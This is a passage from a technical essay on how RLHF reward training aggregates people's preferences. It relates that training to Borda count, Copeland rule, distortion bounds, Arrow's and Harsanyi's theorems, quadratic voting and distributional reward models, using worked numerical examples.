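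Without C, A would beat B. Halpern and colleagues' theorem assumes that developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from some distribution, so common responses appear as opponents more often. In the example, B then comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the draws, and A comes first if C makes up less. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. If the sample contains two wordings of A, two of B and one of C, C's share is a fifth, so A wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but a developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

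Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, so annotators could also exploit the dependence on C. If slightly more than one in six of A's supporters voted for C over B, against their real opinion, B's Borda count would fall below A's and A would win.

### Majority labels change the voting rule

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. The Borda theorem then applies to the labels instead of the votes, so a response's score depends on how many opponents it defeats, not on its margins of victory. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule. In the example, A defeats both opponents and comes first.

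A Condorcet winner is a response that defeats every other response in a majority vote. The Copeland rule always ranks such a response first, while Borda count may not. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that most pairs have at most one label, so the data contain wins and losses without margins, and training finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. They see this as a reason why reward training works well in practice.

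With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single annotator's vote. Suppose three random annotators each judge one of the three pairs in the example. A wins both its comparisons with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. B wins both with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, also 36 per cent. In 24 per cent of cases the three labels form a cycle, so no response wins both its comparisons. The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which are as likely to favour B as A. A network that generalises across many similar pairs will also average the single labels into vote shares, which leads back to the Borda result. The Copeland result is more reliable where a large panel votes on each pair.

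### How much pull each person has

The result by Aouad and colleagues that training weights people by the variance of their choices describes the same loss from another direction. To state it exactly, let β_i list how much person i values each feature of a response, and let X list the feature differences between two responses, so that X · β_i is the person's utility gap. If X is normally distributed, standard training recovers values proportional to

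average over people of w_i · β_i, where w_i = average over pairs of σ′(X · β_i)

(These β_i are people's tastes and are unrelated to the drift penalty β.) The slope of the logistic curve, σ′, equals σ(1 − σ), which is the variance of a yes-or-no choice.

The formula follows because training balances predicted and actual votes, here for each feature. Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution, turns the average of X · σ(X · β_i) into person i's average slope times β_i, up to a constant that is the same for everyone.

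A person with a small weight can still have influence, because the weight multiplies large preferences. In the table below, strength is the typical size of a person's utility gaps in units of choice noise, and pull is the weight times the strength.

| Strength | Weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

Somebody who feels ten times as strongly has less than twice the pull, and beyond that point extra strength adds almost nothing. Under Aouad and colleagues' assumption of normally distributed features, a person's weight goes to zero as their certainty grows, but their pull approaches a constant. The constant pull agrees with the Borda result, in which everyone who votes firmly counts the same, no matter how much they care. Aouad and colleagues write that training ignores the most certain people in the limit, but this is true only of the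 weight.

In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30 per cent prefer B by 10. A wins 51 per cent of the vote, although the average gap is 2.3 units in favour of B. Each person in the minority does affect the result more than each person in the majority. Someone who prefers A by 1 unit votes for it only 73 per cent of the time, 23 points more than a coin toss, while someone who prefers B by 10 votes for it almost every time, about 50 points more. One strong opponent of A therefore cancels out about 2.2 mild supporters, but would have to cancel out ten for the vote to follow the average gap. Aouad and colleagues calculate that A wins whenever its mild supporters make up more than 68.4 per cent of the population, however strongly the others prefer B.

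A reward model can also err when people's tastes lie symmetrically around the average, as in another example by Aouad and colleagues. The example has two features, which we can call accuracy and friendliness. Half the people value accuracy at 2 and friendliness at −1, while the other half value accuracy at 0 and friendliness at 1. The average values are 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. The first group has stronger preferences, so training gives it 41 per cent of the total weight and the second group 59 per cent. The reward model's values are then 0.81 for accuracy and 0.19 for friendliness.

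If one answer is friendlier than another by 1 unit and less accurate by 0.2, this reward model scores the friendlier answer higher, because the 0.19 it gains for friendliness is slightly more than the 0.2 × 0.81 it loses for accuracy. But the friendlier answer is 0.2 units worse for the average person, and only 46 per cent of votes favour it.

### Learning only which side has the majority

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator to avoid such errors. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with a count of the votes that the reward model's ranking contradicts. The size of the reward gap does not affect this count, so getting one pair wrong to match the margin on another does not lower the loss.

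The method relies on the assumption that people's departures from the average are symmetric. Under this assumption, the majority favours the response with the higher average utility. If responses A and B have the same average utility, opposite departures cancel and the vote is tied. Raising A's average above B's then makes everyone more likely to vote for A, which gives A the majority. A ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair is therefore also the ranking by average utility. Standard training can go wrong even when symmetry holds, as the accuracy example shows.

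Training directly on the count of contradicted votes is difficult because a small change in the scores usually leaves the count unchanged, which provides no slope to train on. Aouad and colleagues instead use a smooth S-shaped curve and make it steeper as training proceeds. They prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about eight times as many votes, compared with four times for typical estimators. The scores also don't measure the size of the gap between responses, which a developer needs to trade quality against drift from the starting model.

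Researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's answers to a long survey and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one response to the other in each of 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a set of feature weights to each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 as the truth. Standard training disagreed with that average on 11.6 per cent of pairs and the sign estimator on 8.2 per cent. When they made the spread of simulated tastes about three and a half times as wide, the figures rose to 18.2 and 11.2 per cent.

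The sign estimator also did better than a method that used information about which votes came from the same person. That method sorted people into groups and trained a reward model for each group. With two groups, it did better than standard training, but performance got worse with three or five, perhaps because each group had too little data.

These results are encouraging, especially because Aouad and colleagues did not make the simulated tastes symmetric. However, the simulated people disagreed only mildly: two people's chances of preferring a response differed by 10 percentage points on average. A language model that imitates survey respondents may also miss the rare, intense objections that cause the most trouble. Aouad and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version that the sign estimator also predicts preferences more accurately on real human feedback. But real datasets contain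 only votes, not utilities, so better predictions there do not show that the scores are closer to average utility.

The examples so far show where the sign estimator helps.

| Example | Better on average | Bradley-Terry training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, with C as a third response | A | B | A |
| More accurate or friendlier answer | Accurate | Friendly | Accurate |
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 10 | B | A | A |
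| Pell Grant information | Include | Leave out | Leave out |

It fixes the errors that come from fitting margins across several pairs. In the last two examples, the majority prefers the wrong response because only the minority has strong preferences, so a method that finds the majority more reliably will still give the wrong answer. Symmetry also fails in the example with three responses, so the correct answer there is due to luck.

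### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the best average utility that any chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

Their analysis assumes unlimited annotators, utilities between 0 and 1 and the same Bradley-Terry noise for everyone. The bounds depend on a number k, the full range of utility divided by the noise scale. At k = 1, a person who compares the worst possible response with the best possible one still picks the worst 27 per cent of the time. At k = 10, such mistakes almost never happen. If each annotator judges one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

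D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. More reliable annotators make the problem worse, because choice noise is the only thing in their votes that depends on strength of preference.

The proof constructs a population whose votes give no information about which response is best. Suppose k = 10 and there are many responses, one of which is special. 4.8 per cent of people value the special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These votes balance exactly, so every pair of responses ends in a tie. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but a developer can only find it by guessing.

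A ratio makes this case look worse than it is, because the loss is less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and nearly everyone in the population is almost indifferent. The bound shows that a factor of five is possible, but it does not establish how often developers will encounter such populations or how much their users would suffer.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training without a drift penalty is at most D², which is 25 for k = 10, and that for large k it is at least about k. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves a distortion of D, the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half the votes, on average, against any other mix, and does so without computing scores. In the example with A, B and C, that mix consists only of A.

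In the proof for Nash learning, a person's chance of voting for x over y exceeds one half by at most k · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)), where L = 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic curve and ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k is its average slope over the whole range. This bound is linear in utility, so it also holds for averages over people. The Nash mix wins at least half the votes against the mix with the highest average utility, so L times the Nash mix's average utility must be at least ℓ times the highest. The highest average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash mix's, and L/ℓ equals D. Borda count compares each response with typical opponents instead of the best one, so its proof uses the bound twice and the factor D appears twice.

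Standard training can do far worse if the chatbot has to stay close to its starting model. Suppose C is an excellent response that appears in nearly all comparisons but that the starting model almost never produces. The chatbot must then choose between A and B. Annotators rarely compare these two with each other, so their scores depend on how often each beats C. Suppose also that k = 10 and that nearly everybody values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A beats C about 2.2 times, so B gets the higher score even though A's average utility is 500 times as high. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with k.

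The example depends on tiny differences between very rare votes, which nobody could measure in a real dataset. It also depends on a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the chatbot can give. Developers often draw both from the same model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. They show that the distortion has no upper limit if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. They think this could be a problem for Chatbot Arena, because it shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

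A developer who knows something about each user can get a stronger guarantee. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to chatbots that give different answers to different groups of users, such as groups defined by account settings. The method achieves the bound D for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per user. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

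They tested this using people's ratings of four coffees as the known utilities. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure the result. In the group that fared worst, the distortion was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the new method. Both figures are much closer to 1 than the worst-case bounds for reliable annotators, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the answers a chatbot might give.

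### The case for Borda-like aggregation

All these results use average utility as the standard, which may not be the right goal. A developer might prefer a rule that limits the influence of strong feelings. If 99 per cent of people gain 1 unit from a response and 1 per cent lose 200, the average is −1.01, so the 1 per cent can veto the response under average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count limits their influence because a person can at most move a response from the bottom of their own ranking to the top.

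Borda count also protects minorities from narrow majorities. In an example with five responses, 51 per cent of people rank one response first, 49 per cent rank it last, and everybody ranks another response second. Majority voting selects the divisive response, because 51 per cent of people prefer it to each of the others. Its Borda count is 51 per cent of the maximum, while the response that everybody ranks second gets 75 per cent and wins. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer.

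Borda count does not always favour compromise. A response that half the people rank first and half rank last has a Borda count of 50 per cent, and so does one that everyone ranks in the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two cases cannot be told apart from vote shares on pairs. Suppose two people rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B. If they changed their rankings to A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still be tied one to one, but A would no longer be the second choice of both people. It would be one person's first choice and the other's last. A developer who wants to avoid divisive responses therefore needs more information than the vote shares.

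Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic objection that Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. That may be acceptable for a question about tax law but less so for a poem. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training applies Borda count even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. Developers who use the standard loss therefore favour compromise over distinctiveness, even if they never considered the choice.

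## Should strength of feeling count, and can it be compared between people?

Reward training ranks responses roughly by Borda count, so a person who cares a great deal about a response has little more influence than one who cares somewhat. Political theorists have long argued about whether a voting rule should work that way, and economists have argued about whether anyone could compare people's feelings well enough to do otherwise.

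### A mild majority against an intense minority

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of them don't much mind, but Mr Smith badly wants to sit and chat. He is too tired for bridge or a film and has listened to chamber music all afternoon. Some theorists would let him have his way even if the other three all preferred the same alternative.

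The political scientist Robert Dahl had raised the same problem for whole countries in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, he says someone may accept majority rule when both sides care roughly equally, but find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority strongly prefers another. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, he did not think any constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem.

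*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a town deciding whether to pay for a park. Families with young children and elderly people would benefit greatly, but a bare majority would mildly prefer not to spend the money. To compare how different rules handle this, suppose the town could also choose a small garden, which is cheaper, and that 100 residents have the following utilities on a common scale.

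| Residents | Nothing | Garden | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 in the mild majority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 in families with children | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 elderly people | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Each of the three rules picks a different winner.

| Rule | Nothing | Garden | Park | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Beats both others 55–45 | Beats the park 75–25 | Loses to both others | Nothing |
| Borda count | 55% | 60% | 35% | Garden |
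| Average utility | 1.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | Park |

The garden wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Multiplying the families' utilities by a hundred would not change the first two rows.

### Why Arrow admitted only rankings

The park clearly wins on average utility, but only if a unit means the same for everybody. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no common unit exists. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote, in a passage that Sen (1999) quotes in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Dividing the families' figures by 20 would not change their choices, since they would still prefer the park to the garden by the same proportion. But the garden would then have the highest average, 1.8, compared with 1.25 for the park and 1.1 for neither. On Robbins's view, no observation could show which set of figures is right.

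Kenneth Arrow shared this view when he founded modern social choice theory in 1951. He wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", and he allowed a voting rule to use only each person's ranking of the options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he did not deny that some preferences are stronger than others, but he thought nobody can say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference.

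Arrow then asked which rules meet five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the result agrees.
- The result for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

His impossibility theorem proves that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority rule can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Borda count avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition, because how it ranks two options can depend on a third.

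Arrow's restriction also excludes ordinary grades. Someone who calls A good and B acceptable gives the same ranking as someone who calls A good and B terrible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow acknowledged late in his life that letting voters grade options "changes the nature of voting", and rules based on grades can meet versions of all five conditions. But they work only if people use the grades similarly. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", grades carry no more information than rankings. Strength labels such as "slightly better" have the same weakness. Kendall and Carey already doubted that polls asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way a political system could use.

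### What comparisons make possible

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing rankings with utility numbers and specifying which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful. He proved that the impossibility remains even when the numbers show how strongly each person prefers one option to another, if each person has a private scale. When each scale can be stretched separately, dividing the families' utilities by 20 doesn't change the information in the town's figures. A rule must therefore give the same answer before and after the division, but average utility gives different answers.

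Comparisons between people remove it, and different comparisons permit different rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out.

| What can be compared | Example | Rule it permits | Choice in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of utility | A family with no park is worse off than a majority resident with a garden | Maximin: make the worst-off person as well off as possible | Garden |
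| Gains and losses | A family gains ten times as much from the park as a majority resident loses | Highest total or average utility | Park |

Ranking options by average utility does not require people's scales to share a zero point. Adding 50 to all of one person's scores raises every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

The comparisons also don't have to be exact. Sen points out that few people would hesitate to say that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. In the town, if the park is chosen over the garden, the families gain 375 units in total and the other residents lose 75. The park therefore keeps the highest average unless we have overstated the families' feelings by more than a factor of five relative to everybody else's. Likewise, with the utilities assumed earlier for the college admissions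 chatbot, information about the Pell Grant remains worth showing unless we have overstated the low-income students' benefit by more than a factor of 2.5.

Partial comparisons of this kind weaken Robbins's objection considerably, since it applies much more to close decisions than to lopsided ones. Sen also borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that people could hardly understand other minds without comparing them with their own. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) goes further, arguing that the philosophy behind Robbins's view led Arrow and most economists to interpret the theorem in an unnecessary way and left the profession without an accepted language for information about utility beyond what choices reveal.

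But accurate comparison alone would not make feelings a fair measure of what people need. Sen warns that people living with lasting poverty or oppression often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so they may want an improvement only mildly even though it would do them a great deal of good.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Even if people's utilities are comparable, it doesn't follow that one should add them. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so in 1955. It has three premises:

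1. Each person's ranking of uncertain prospects follows expected utility theory, so that a prospect is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The overall ranking, of what is better for the group, follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

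Expected utility theory measures strength of preference through gambles. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and is indifferent between a strawberry and a coin toss that decides whether they get a banana or a coconut. If the banana has a utility of 1 and the coconut has a utility of 0, the strawberry has a utility of 0.5.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use the same fruit to explain why the premises lead to a sum. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of a good fruit either way, so by the third premise the two tosses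 are equally good overall. Write V for the overall value of an outcome, with Ann's fruit first. Since V follows expected utility theory,

V(apple, strawberry) + V(coconut, coconut) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry)

If V is 0 when both get coconuts, the value of pleasing both Ann and Bob is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking has to match hers, so her part of V is her utility times some weight. The same holds for Bob, so V is a weighted sum of their utilities.

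The third premise is ethically loaded, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) point out. The first coin toss always gives Ann and Bob the same outcome, whereas the second always gives only one of them a coconut. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer the first, even though each person's chances are the same in both.

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Someone who prefers a guaranteed strawberry to an 80 per cent chance of a banana may just dislike risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one.

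She accepts another objection that matters more here, which is that the theorem does not fix the weights. Giving every resident of the town a weight of 1 selects the park, and giving the families a weight of 1/20 selects the garden, and both choices satisfy all three premises. Harsanyi's argument is therefore a reason to add utilities only once somebody has found a common unit by other means.

Harsanyi also proposed imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the town, this observer could expect a utility of 6.0 from the park and 3.0 from the garden. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for protecting the worst-off, which would favour the garden. Both versions rely on the comparison that Robbins rejected, because the observer has to compare being one person with being another.

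### Putting everybody on the same scale

A common fix is to rescale each person's utilities before averaging them. One method sets everybody's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. A majority resident's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and a family member's 0, 5 and 20 become 0, 0.25 and 1. The family member had ten times as much at stake before scaling, but afterward both have the same amount at stake.

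Another method subtracts each person's average from their utilities and divides the result by their standard deviation, the typical distance of their utilities from that average. The majority resident's figures become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the family member's become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so the tenfold difference again disappears.

| Utilities averaged | Nothing | Garden | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
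| Original | 1.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Scaled to the same range | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Scaled to the same standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |

Both methods put the park last, although its original average was twice that of its nearest rival. The scaling assumes, without evidence, that the residents care equally.

The two methods can also give different results. If one of the 55 majority residents had the elderly people's preferences instead, scaling to the same range would select the garden, while scaling to the same standard deviation would still select nothing. A developer would need a reason to treat one method as the correct measure of equal concern.

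With only two options, either method gives everyone who has a preference the same strength. The average gap then depends only on how many people are on each side, so it contains the same information as the vote share. Rescaling utilities separately for each pair of AI responses would therefore discard all the intensity information a developer had collected.

A longer list of options preserves some information about strength of feeling, but makes the result depend on the list. Suppose the town also considers a waste incinerator, which everybody rates at −20. The mild majority's preference for saving money now covers only a small part of their range. Scaling everyone's ratings to the same range gives averages of 0.83 for nothing, 0.88 for the garden and 0.94 for the park, so adding an option that nobody wants makes the park win. The incinerator helps because in this example it is equally bad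 for everyone, which makes it a common reference point. But knowing that it is equally bad already requires comparing feelings between people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's moral objection to treating everyone's best options as equally good and everyone's worst options as equally bad. One person may be content with cheap food while another is satisfied only with caviar. Scaling their preferences to the same range counts the first person's cheap meal as equal to the second person's caviar, which seems unfair to the person with modest tastes.

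Scaling is more reasonable when people's numbers differ because they use the scale differently. An annotator who calls every preferred response "significantly better" may just use that label more readily than others do. But scaling also removes any real differences in how much people care, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of difference it has removed. The same problem arises when annotators state their preferences in money.

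### When people have a reason to misreport

A rule that uses more information than a simple vote also gives people more ways to manipulate it. In the town, the garden wins the Borda count if everybody is honest. Residents in the majority can lower its score by falsely ranking the park above it. If between 11 and 39 of them do so, their favourite option, "nothing", wins. If more than 40 do so, the park wins, which is the outcome they like least.

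Borda is said to have replied to this kind of criticism that he intended his scheme for honest people. Other ranking rules have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that voters can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking under any rule that always picks a single winner and has at least three possible winners, unless one person dictates the result. In practice, a voter needs to know a good deal about the other votes to gain from a false ranking. Paid annotators are less likely to try than users who rate a chatbot they depend on, because annotators rarely see one another's answers or have much stake in the result.

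Lying is easier when people report intensities. In the town, the park's total utility is 600 and the total for doing nothing is 110. If one majority resident claims that saving the money is worth 500 instead of 2, the total for doing nothing rises to 608 and that resident alone changes the outcome. Limiting reports to a scale from 0 to 10 prevents this, but people can still give 10 to their favourite and 0 to its main rival. If everyone does that with two options, the outcome is the same as in a majority vote.

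Using the median grade instead of the average makes exaggeration less effective. If the 55 majority residents all call "nothing" good, its median grade is good, however low the others grade it. This also means that the families' sincere feelings make no difference.

Posner and Weyl propose quadratic voting, which charges people more to express stronger preferences. People can buy as many votes as they like, and the total price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and twenty cost 400. Each further vote costs more than the last, so people stop when the next one is no longer worth its price to them. If everyone thinks an extra vote has the same chance of changing the outcome, a person with ten times as much at stake buys ten times as many votes and pays a hundred times as much. If the price per vote were fixed, anyone who found one vote worth buying would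 want to keep buying.

Suppose the town uses this method to choose between the park and doing nothing, and each resident buys one vote for every unit of utility at stake. Doing nothing gets 55 × 2 = 110 votes. The park gets 25 × 20 = 500 from the families and 20 × 5 = 100 from the elderly, so it wins 600 to 110.

If the credits are money, however, the result also depends on wealth. Suppose the families and the elderly are poor, and giving up a dollar hurts them ten times as much as it hurts the majority. They will then buy a tenth as many votes, 60 in total, and lose to the majority's 110, even though they care about the outcome as much as before.

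Giving everyone the same budget of artificial credits avoids this, but it brings back the assumption that everyone cares equally overall. With 100 credits each and a single decision, everyone buys ten votes and the majority wins. With many decisions, people can show which ones matter most to them by spending more credits on those, but someone who has more at stake in every decision still cannot show that.

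### The case for counting people equally

One argument for ignoring intensity is that giving everyone an equal vote shows them equal respect. According to Democracy Paradox (2019), a politics blog, Dahl later wrote that political equality is the only justification for majority rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

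May's theorem is weaker support for majority rule than it seems, because its voters can only vote for or against, which excludes intensity from the start. Average utility also treats people alike, since swapping two people's utilities would not change the result. The disagreement is about whether equality means giving everyone the same say or giving the same weight to equal gains and losses. Someone who favours an equal say can reasonably complain that calm people lose influence to excitable ones under average utility.

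Equal votes, like Borda count, also limit the power of fanatics. If the resident who reported a utility of 500 was sincere, averaging utilities would let that one person block the park, even out of dislike of the neighbours. Kendall and Carey take intensity seriously, but they also reject the view that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense. They think a government should pay attention to strong feelings because ignoring them loses it cooperation it needs.

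People who have learned to expect little may also benefit from equal votes, because their votes count in full even when their wishes are too muted to add much to a sum of intensities. But equal votes protect only those who vote. Sen notes that low turnout leaves the interests of some groups, such as African Americans, poorly represented in American politics. People missing from a panel of annotators are poorly represented in the same way.

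Equal votes do the most harm to groups that are always outnumbered. The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, thought that a lukewarm majority would rarely override a passionate minority except where the minority was permanent or alienated. Losses can even out over many decisions, since someone who loses one vote may win the next, but low-income students lose every time if a chatbot leaves out grants, fee waivers and everything else that only they need.

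A developer who gives more weight to equal say than to this drawback can defend the vote share as a training target. A share of 75 per cent for response A means that three in four people prefer it. This measure counts each person once and requires no comparison of feelings. The resulting scores measure how much support a response has, so the developer should not present them as measures of how much good it does.

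## Can a reward model learn division of opinion separately from quality?

Developers have to find the pairs that divide people before they can do anything about them. Collecting several votes on every pair would reveal many of them, but it costs several times as much as collecting one. A cheaper option would be a reward model that predicts from the text both how good people find a response on average and how much they disagree about it.

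### Reward gaps on divided pairs

An ordinary reward model would already help if it gave a small reward gap to pairs that annotators disagree on. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's vote as a separate example. For each held-out pair, the researchers computed the probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher. This probability is 50 per cent when the gap is zero and rises as the gap widens.

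| Held-out pairs | Number | Trained on majorities | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed: nobody opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Tied: most annotators called it a tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Divided | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Strongly divided: significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |

Ties got the smallest gaps, as they should. But divided pairs got about the same gaps as agreed ones, and strongly divided pairs, a subset of the divided group, got the largest. Training on all votes lowered every figure by 8 to 14 points and hardly changed the pattern.

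The researchers then tested how well a small gap identifies the strongly divided pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The models they trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and Nemotron, a much larger public reward model from NVIDIA, scored 0.40 on MultiPref, so the gap did not help find divided pairs. With so few strongly divided pairs, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.04, so most of these results are compatible with guessing.

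### Why training on all votes was not enough

Training on separate votes has the same optimum as training on soft labels, so the second column of results also tests soft labels. Even a reward model that predicted every vote share perfectly would assign a gap of zero to both a tie and an even split.

The models in the table had not learned even that much. An average forecast of 66 per cent is plausible for divided pairs, where the vote might be three to one, but 67 per cent is oddly low for agreed pairs, where nobody voted against the majority's choice. The reward model evidently could not predict from the text which pairs people would agree on, so it gave both groups similar probabilities.

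One likely reason is that the reward model gives each response a single score and uses it in every comparison. If most annotators like detailed answers, the model learns to raise the score of any detailed answer. It then predicts a gap between two responses whenever one is much more detailed, and annotators often disagree about those pairs.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

A distributional reward model gives each response two numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ. It treats one person's judgement of the response as a random draw from a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation. The person prefers A if the draw for A is higher, which happens with probability

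P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. This is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, except that a neural network now computes the dispersions from the text. If A's mean is 1 unit above B's and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92 per cent of the time. With spreads of 3, it wins only 59 per cent of the time.

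If two responses have equal means, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote, whether their spreads are narrow (a tie) or wide (a split). Votes on that pair alone therefore can't distinguish a tie from a split, but comparisons with other responses can. A divisive response loses more often to weak opponents and wins more often against strong ones than a response with the same mean and a narrower spread. Suppose a response has a mean of 0, and its opponents have a spread of 1. If its own spread is 0.1, it beats an opponent with a mean of −1 in 84 per cent of votes and one with a mean of +1 in 16 per cent. If its spread is 3, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent.

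Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced reward models of this kind for chatbots in 2023 and trained them on −log P for each observed choice. They also tried a categorical version, which assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores instead of fitting a normal curve. The probability that A wins is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with equal scores counting half. Unlike a normal curve, the categorical version can put half its weight at each end of the scale.

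To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted the explained variance from regression:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

If the variance of the means across responses is 4 and the average squared spread is 1, r² is 0.8. On the Anthropic labels, the mean-and-spread model had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the hidden criterion, but they gave different figures for the same helpfulness labels, so r² is comparable only within one type of model.

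The spread can also change which response ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.5, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −2.5, compared with −0.2 for the refusal. On jailbreak prompts, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer 32 per cent of the time when ranking by the mean and 13 per cent when ranking by the 1st percentile, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For the mean-and-spread model, the rate fell from 31 to 20 per cent. When ranking by the mean, both models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard reward model, whose rate was 25 per cent.

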